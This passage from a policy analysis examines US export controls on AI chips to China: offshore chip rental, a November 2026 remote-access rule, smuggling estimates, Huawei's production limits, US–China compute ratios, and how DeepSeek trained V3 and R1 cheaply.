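China's Hopper purchases made up about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter, so losing those sales matters little to the company. The purchases are more significant as compute. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 H200s. A laboratory that had them all and used them at 40% of their top speed could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, in about six months. Probably no single Chinese laboratory received the whole shipment. Even so, a government convinced that compute would decide a race to superintelligence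 would have been unwise to license sales on that scale in return for a share of the revenue.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use advanced chips without owning them by renting computing capacity over a network. The Commerce Department had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 that providing such capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese-headquartered companies have needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world since November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this in guidance in May. That requirement covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but it did not stop a Singaporean company from buying the same chips, installing them there and renting them to customers in China.

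Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Renting out the chips was legal, but investigators suspect that some of them physically went to China, which would have been illegal.

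ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later, and the Justice Department has since taken over the criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through it on the way to Malaysia. Megaspeed said in 2025 that it obeyed American export law, and Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no reason to think anyone had diverted the chips.

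In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him within two weeks. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

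### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department filed a rule against offshore rental on 16 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data centre anywhere will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips legally. Officials will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts recommender systems like those that shops and social media companies run.

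"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Running at 40% of their top speed for a hundred days, those chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one two-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. That is enough for research and modest training runs but far too little for a frontier model. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one, so a renter cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training run between connected sites.

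Inference is easier to divide, because copies of a finished model can answer users from separate data centres that exchange no data. A Chinese company might therefore keep its use of each supplier below the threshold. The exemption for recommender systems is another possible loophole, because the same chips can train a language model, and officials would have to know what was running on them to enforce the rule.

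The rule also requires licences for nearly all sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule does not cover chips in data centres in the United States, because they are not exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

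The rule's text makes it effective on publication in the *Federal Register*, which was on 19 November, though ABC News and TechSpot wrote that it took effect immediately. Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to companies from the listed countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The text contains no general grace period for companies with pending chip sales, although Johnson wrote that the 90 days apply to them. Qualifying shipments already in transit have a separate 30-day allowance, which ends on 21 December according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

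The administration was divided over the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that unprecedented and took it to mean that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China during a trade truce. In Congress, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race". The idea of an AI race with China has firmer support among legislators than in the administration,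 which also wants a trade deal.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may return once officials begin to grant licences.

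### Smuggling

Physical smuggling is harder to measure than rental because smugglers hide it. The largest criminal case concerns servers that Supermicro, an American company, builds around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that the conspirators set out dummy servers for inspectors to find. They did not charge Supermicro, which said the alleged conduct broke its policies.

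Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the whole trade much higher, estimating that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, compared with about 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Their public evidence comes from customs records, in which China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as Taiwan reports sending there. Most of that mismatch is innocent and arises because Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and as an import from Taiwan in China's.

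The price is more suspicious than the gap. The customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but units arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate from these records that the trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

If a server with eight AI chips costs $400,000, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, which would draw perhaps 0.4 gigawatts including cooling. This is only about a quarter of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, and some of these servers could have been licensed H200s. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, other routes or the private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The customs records are good evidence of a large trade in AI servers through third countries, but they do not establish the total. Still, 0.4 gigawatts is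 several times what the licensed $2.4 billion would have bought.

### The dispute over effect

Supporters of the controls say they hold Chinese laboratories back, and the best evidence for this is what Chinese companies have done to get chips. They have rented chips thousands of kilometres away, and in one quarter they spent $2.4 billion on a type of chip that Nvidia introduced in 2023. This is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China has plenty of compute. But American laboratories also want more chips than they can get, and Anthropic concedes that Chinese laboratories have less money. A shortage in China therefore does not prove that the controls caused it. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than their critics in Washington suppose.

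Export controls that leak still raise the price of chips, delay their arrival and leave them in scattered lots that are hard to combine for training, so the amount of smuggling and rental does not settle whether the controls have failed. If smuggled and rented chips provided a third of China's compute and Washington cut off all of them, the American compute advantage would grow by half. Using the same calculation of lead times as for Anthropic's paper, this would add about three months to the American lead if algorithms stood still, and about six weeks if their efficiency grew sixfold a year. A leak worth a great deal of money can therefore change the lead by less than the usual interval between two model releases.

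Huang objects that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. He had lobbied Trump for looser rules, arguing that American companies selling abroad would hold back their Chinese rivals. This is plausible, since a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its orders pay for better chips and software. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before the controls, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 even though Washington was willing to allow them. Beijing was prepared to give up compute in the short term to become independent. American sales could not have kept China dependent against its government's wishes, although they might have slowed the move to Chinese chips. The H20 episode is also weak evidence against the race claim, since a government intent on reaching superintelligence first would have had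 reason to take every chip it could get.

Chip controls increase demand for Huawei's chips by blocking Nvidia's, while controls on chipmaking tools limit how many Huawei can supply. If Huawei already sells every chip its manufacturers can make, extra demand raises its prices and investment but takes several years to raise its output. The controls could then hold China back in the 2020s and strengthen it in the 2030s, which would be worthwhile for the United States only if rapid AI progress comes early.

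Prices would help to separate these accounts. If the same Nvidia server costs much more in Shenzhen than in Singapore, the controls are making compute scarce in China. If the difference is small, leaks have offset most of the controls' effect. The data-centre rule will provide a second test after 17 February 2027. Chinese laboratories that depended on rented chips will probably then postpone large training runs or move them home. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects training to move to China while inference stays abroad. If these laboratories keep releasing models on schedule and fall no further behind, then either rented compute mattered little or they found a substitute, and telling which would require records of where the chips went.

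Testing the claim about China's chip industry requires comparing what China built with what it would have built anyway. The 2026 sales allow a rough comparison, because Chinese companies could buy H200s for a while and then could not. If Huawei's orders had fallen during the sales and recovered after the halt, American chips would have been displacing Chinese ones, as Huang argues. If Huawei had a waiting list throughout, the H200s added to China's compute without displacing Chinese chips.

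## Huawei and the limits of chip production in China

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the supply of its Ascend AI chips fell far short of demand in China and urged suppliers to increase production faster, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The H200s that Nvidia sold in 2026 therefore probably added to China's compute without taking many orders from Huawei. Xu also believed that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, though he gave no figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* had already concluded the same, measured by the chips' rated speed, and attributed Huawei's lead to the pause in Nvidia's official exports to China.

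### From wafer to working chip

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet ones and prints the finest layers in several passes. This takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because China probably won't have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines before then. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said in September 2026 that such machines were still in development.

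After printing, the factory cuts the wafer into dies, the rectangles of silicon that go into chips. Defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer, so the share of working dies (the yield) falls exponentially with their size:

$$Y = e^{-dA}$$

*Y* is the yield, *d* is the number of defects per unit area, and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those work, the same defect rate would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The 70% is an assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's yield, but it helps to explain Huawei's strange choice to use smaller dies in its newer AI chip. The Ascend 910C of 2025 had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. At the assumed defect rate, a wafer yields enough good dies for about 9 chips of the older design or 31 of the newer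 one.

The 950's smaller dies make it slower than the 910C by the measure used in American export rules. Huawei could use large dies in the 910C partly because it had obtained them from TSMC through a shell company, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's long-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack dies. A stack works only if both of its dies work. At the same defect rate, about half of stacks of two phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei is starting with phones and does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030.

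### Memory

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers the tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the American export controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The main domestic supplier is CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting production of this memory on 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

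Huawei has split the Ascend 950 into two versions to conserve scarce, fast memory. The 950PR is meant for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. The 950DT uses the fast memory and generates the answer, the step where memory speed matters most. Reuters reported in September that quotes for a 950DT card had risen 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), and that memory costs were pushing up prices at other Chinese chipmakers too.

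Memory was probably a worse shortage for Huawei in 2025 than factory capacity, though Yu has said that China's advanced chip factories cannot keep up with demand either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies that year, enough for 750,000 two-die chips, but had enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Huawei now designs memory itself and will present a paper on it in February 2027, according to the Japanese site すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). It still needs factories that can mass-produce the design.

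### Software

The chips Huawei does deliver are harder to use than Nvidia's. Its programming tools, CANN, are years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Software can matter as much as a new generation of hardware. On one Nvidia system, switching from one inference program to another raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second per chip.

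Huawei could therefore gain a lot without making more chips, and Chinese laboratories have reason to help. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published software that lets developers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips. But Huawei counts only 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models.

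A few Chinese developers have reportedly trained AI models on domestic chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that Zhipu was the only notable laboratory to disclose in its training documentation that it had used Huawei's Ascend chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* set out to check. Accounts of DeepSeek's V4 conflict. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) mentions reports that DeepSeek trained it on Huawei chips, while Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek's latest model at the time used banned American chips.

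### One chip against another

The closest match to the 950DT in Nvidia's range is the B300, which Nvidia was selling in volume in 2026.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on 4-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75 times |
| Memory (GB) | 144 | 288 | 2 times |
| Memory speed (GB/s) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2 times |
| Approximate price | $35,000 | $40,000 | |

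Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, at which it offers the same memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the prices Reuters reported, the B300 offers about 1.75 times the memory speed and six times the arithmetic per dollar. A Chinese company cannot legally import a B300, so it may pay Huawei's price anyway.

Power use is easier to compare across whole data centres. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same rated speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed more than 10 gigawatts,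 or roughly 0.7 kilowatts each. Huawei's site therefore uses about three times as much power as the world average for the same rated speed. It runs older Ascend chips, the 910B and 910C, so a site with 950s might use less.

### Many weak chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* counts 6,912 optical modules in the system, each of which converts electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia joins 72 chips in a single rack with copper wire, which uses less power but only works over short distances. Huawei would need 486 of its 950DTs to match one Nvidia rack of 72 B300s on 4-bit arithmetic. Those 486 chips would have more than three times the rack's total memory bandwidth, so linking suits inference better than training.

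The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 chips, which on paper equals 17 Nvidia racks. At that size Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Traffic between distant chips shares links that may be congested, so the system works well only if the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

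The links between chips use a lot of electricity. Huawei says the next version, the Atlas 960, will replace 48,000 ordinary modules with 5,500 of a new type and save more than 550 kilowatts. The system links 4,096 chips, so the saving is about 134 watts per chip. Huawei had planned to link 15,488 chips, and 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, quotes experts who blame the reduction on shortages of factory capacity and memory.

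### Four per cent of Nvidia

Anthropic's *2028* paper says that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures come from the Council on Foreign Relations, which multiplied the speed of each chip in the two companies' published plans by assumed production. Anthropic does not mention that they are the Council's high estimate, which assumes Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, against 6.75 million and about 10.1 million for Nvidia. The Council's middle estimate halves Huawei's production and gives less than 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027, so Anthropic could have made its point with lower figures.

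Epoch AI instead based its estimate on how many chips could be made with the memory available from each source. It estimated 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, including 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the older 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%.

Two different methods giving nearly the same share is fairly good evidence, but the Council's view of Huawei's output was too low for at least one year if Epoch AI is right. The Council treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as an aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now gives 800,000 as its central estimate. Much of that output relied on foreign parts that Huawei cannot easily replace. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's advantage in 2026 at nearly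 200-fold and divides it into two factors:

$$\text{compute gap} = \text{ratio of usable memory} \times \text{ratio of compute per gigabyte}$$

Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in 2028 to be 11-fold in memory and 9-fold in computing per gigabyte, or about 100-fold in total computing power. More memory will help Huawei, but its slower processors will hold it back more than they do now.

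The production news since September suggests less than 4% for 2026. Xu said that few 950PRs were on the market yet and that Huawei was still testing 950DT systems, with large deliveries to start around the end of the year or in early 2027. Epoch AI's total for 2026 includes more than a million of these two chips, so the true number may be well below 1.5 million.

Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, reports that Huawei's next chip will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. The Council assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year. If all 4 million chips were the new model, which should be twice as fast, the Council's 2% would become 4%. Huawei would still have to obtain enough memory for them.

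Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Reuters reported that a smaller company, Iluvatar CoreX, had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips. If Huawei supplies about 80% of Chinese-made AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes, China's total is a quarter higher than Huawei's, or about 5% of Nvidia's output. But Google and Amazon also make large numbers of their own chips, so comparing the two countries' totals doesn't narrow the gap much.

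### Seven, ten or eleven to one

China does much better than 4% in comparisons of national compute, mainly because these count chips accumulated over several years, including American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. That ratio of about seven to one matches the figure Dan Wang gives, without a source, in Freedom Frequency. Epoch's estimate counts chips by location, so an Nvidia chip in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents it.

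MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives the US and China shares of 75% and 15%, or five to one, for 2025 and 2026. It cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve (2026), which warns that its Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world total at about 11%, measured in gigawatts. This measure overstates China's share of computing power, since a gigawatt of Huawei's Ascend chips does less computing than a gigawatt of Nvidia chips.

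The elevenfold advantage that Anthropic quotes is a forecast that assumes Washington tightens its restrictions. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Lin was comparing companies, and American compute is concentrated in a few of them. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, although they rent much of it to others.

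In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about a third of China's compute, which implies a national total of about 2 million. If the United States had 72% of the world's 15 million, its advantage over China was about eight to one without the smuggled chips and a little over five to one with them. Neither ratio includes the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which Epoch AI left out of its smuggling estimate. The most informative ratio for the compute claim would compare the chips that each country's laboratories use, but none of these figures provides it.

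### What Chinese developers say

Lin made the comparison at AGI-Next, a meeting at Tsinghua University in Beijing. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that speakers there put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20%. Lin complained less about the size of training runs than about how little compute was left for research. "We are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand," Lin said, while OpenAI and others were putting enormous resources into the next generation. This supports the more plausible form of the compute claim, which is about a company's whole fleet of chips.

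Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, warned that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening, because American companies keep their best models private. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to five years. He listed better chipmaking among the conditions for this, but also said that China lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". More chips would not directly create that spirit, though a laboratory with spare compute can take more risks.

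According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. It now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. That would be half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but they would have the computing power of only about 80,000 Nvidia H100s. This is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

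These statements make Beijing's resistance to American chips harder to understand. The Council argues that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If so, the refusal is weak evidence that Beijing is indifferent to superintelligence. But after Washington approved the H200, Beijing reportedly urged some companies to pause purchases of that chip too and buy Chinese ones. It would have had little reason to do that if it only wanted better chips, so it was probably also trying to protect its domestic industry.

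### Electricity without chips

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as the leader in energy and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors. Some people expect China's energy advantage to prevail, because it can build power stations faster than anyone else and run inefficient chips in huge numbers. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, provided it could solve its chip problem, but has become more doubtful as the gap in compute has widened.

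China has enough electricity to match US compute. Matching the roughly 11 million H100-equivalents in the United States would take about 23 gigawatts at the Horinger site's 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. China has added an average of more than 300 gigawatts of generating capacity a year since 2020, so it adds that much in about a month, although solar and wind farms produce well below their rated capacity on average. But all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, even by Epoch AI's estimate, so more power stations would not give China more compute until it has more chips.

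Cheap electricity doesn't save much money either. At six cents a kilowatt-hour, running one H100-equivalent at Horinger's efficiency for five years costs about $5,500. The two 950DT cards needed to match an H100 on paper cost about $70,000. Free electricity would cut the combined cost of cards and power by only about 7%.

The argument that China could catch up in compute is stronger for the 2030s. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030 if it masters extreme-ultraviolet lithography while American data centres run short of power. An American power shortage would have to be severe to close the gap on its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, which is less than a fifth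 of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Better chips also produce more compute from a limited power supply. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous Blackwell generation, so an American company that cannot get more power can still increase its compute by replacing old chips. Chinese companies have no similar way around a shortage of chips. Their surplus of electricity will be much more useful if SMIC gets a working extreme-ultraviolet machine.

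## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models

The best-known case against the claim that compute is the binding constraint rests on two open-weight models from DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou. In December 2024 the company released V3, which scored about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and which DeepSeek said cost $5.6 million to train. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. Many people concluded that good algorithms could replace chips.

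To investors, American companies seemed to have ordered far too many chips if 2,048 were enough to train a model this good, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Fortune (2026) wrote a year later that the two models had "reset the entire conversation around AI". Amodei, who runs a competitor, called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" and thought V3 was a more important innovation than R1. He suspected that R1 got the attention because users could read its reasoning, which they could not do with o1.

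### How V3 saves compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts, where the experts are small networks inside the model's layers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of V3's 61 layers have 257 experts each. One of these processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256 by scoring how well each matches the token. Using every parameter on every token would have taken about 18 times as many operations.

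Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others mostly idle. Earlier designs penalised this imbalance during training, which somewhat reduced the model's quality. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score, and lowers that number when the expert is overloaded or raises it when the expert is underused.

The second saving is in memory. As a model generates text, it uses numbers stored for every earlier token, called keys and values. In a standard design with V3's dimensions, each layer would store 32,768 numbers per token. V3 instead stores a compressed version of 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and another 64 that carry information about the token's position. This cuts the memory needed by a factor of 57, which mainly makes inference cheaper.

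DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so one unusually large number can cause the numbers scaled with it to be rounded too coarsely. DeepSeek reduced this problem by scaling numbers in small groups, and kept sensitive parts of the model, such as the router, at higher precision. Nvidia's chips also lost accuracy when adding thousands of 8-bit products, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

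### What $5.6 million paid for

The formula for training compute, applied to V3's active parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens, gives:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

V3's training compute was more than five times Chinchilla's, but about 1/150 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. DeepSeek reported the chip time for each stage and calculated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It later published figures for R1 too.

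| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1 and R1-Zero, on top of V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported are plausible. Dividing the FLOP by the pretraining time gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, which is 35% of an H800's top speed on 16-bit numbers and 17% of its top speed on 8-bit numbers. At that rate, 2,048 chips would finish in 54 days, so DeepSeek did not need a secret cluster to train V3. As Amodei points out, outsiders can check the size of the model but not the number of training tokens, so the FLOP total still depends on the token count DeepSeek reported.

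People misunderstood what the sum covered. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes the cost of earlier research and of all the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of DeepSeek-V2, the earlier model on which DeepSeek had tested its expert design and compressed memory. Nor does it include the cost of training an internal R1-series model whose answers DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. Buying 2,048 H800s, at an assumed $30,000 each, would have cost about $61 million.

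Outsiders can only guess how much DeepSeek spent on research compute. In the three companies that Denain and Wu compared, final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute spending. If V3's $5.6 million run took a similar share, DeepSeek's total would be $25 million to $58 million. Amodei cites an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. That many chips would provide 438 million chip-hours a year, of which V3's official training run would have used 0.6%. Anyone who compares V3's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend is therefore comparing the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies.

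### Reinforcement learning in R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, the version that comes out of pretraining. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers usually train the model on worked solutions written by people first. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that they skipped this stage because they suspected human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could discover.

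For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded an answer if its final result was correct, or if its code passed a set of tests, and if it followed the required format. The training method, group relative policy optimization, then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

*A*ᵢ is the advantage of answer *i*, *r*ᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all 16 rewards. If four answers earn a reward of 1 and twelve earn 0, the successful ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes successful answers more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. An older method uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict rewards. DeepSeek's method doesn't need this network, which saves memory and compute.

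On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of many answers to each question. The answers also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked and revised its work. But its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of readable examples. Reinforcement learning followed, then training on about 800,000 more samples and another round of reinforcement learning.

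R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for o1, but only 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, against 47.0% for o1. Reinforcement learning had improved the model's reasoning much more than its knowledge.

R1's low cost also depended on V3. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves some hard problems, and producing that model took about 95% of the chip time in the table. V3 may also have benefited from other laboratories' work. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pretraining.

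### Did scarcity force the inventions?

One interpretation of these models is that the chip shortage forced DeepSeek to invent methods that narrowed the gap with American laboratories. The best evidence for this is in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), where DeepSeek's engineers describe designing the model around the H800's slow links between chips, a result of American export rules. They avoided a common technique that splits each calculation among several chips, because it needs fast links.

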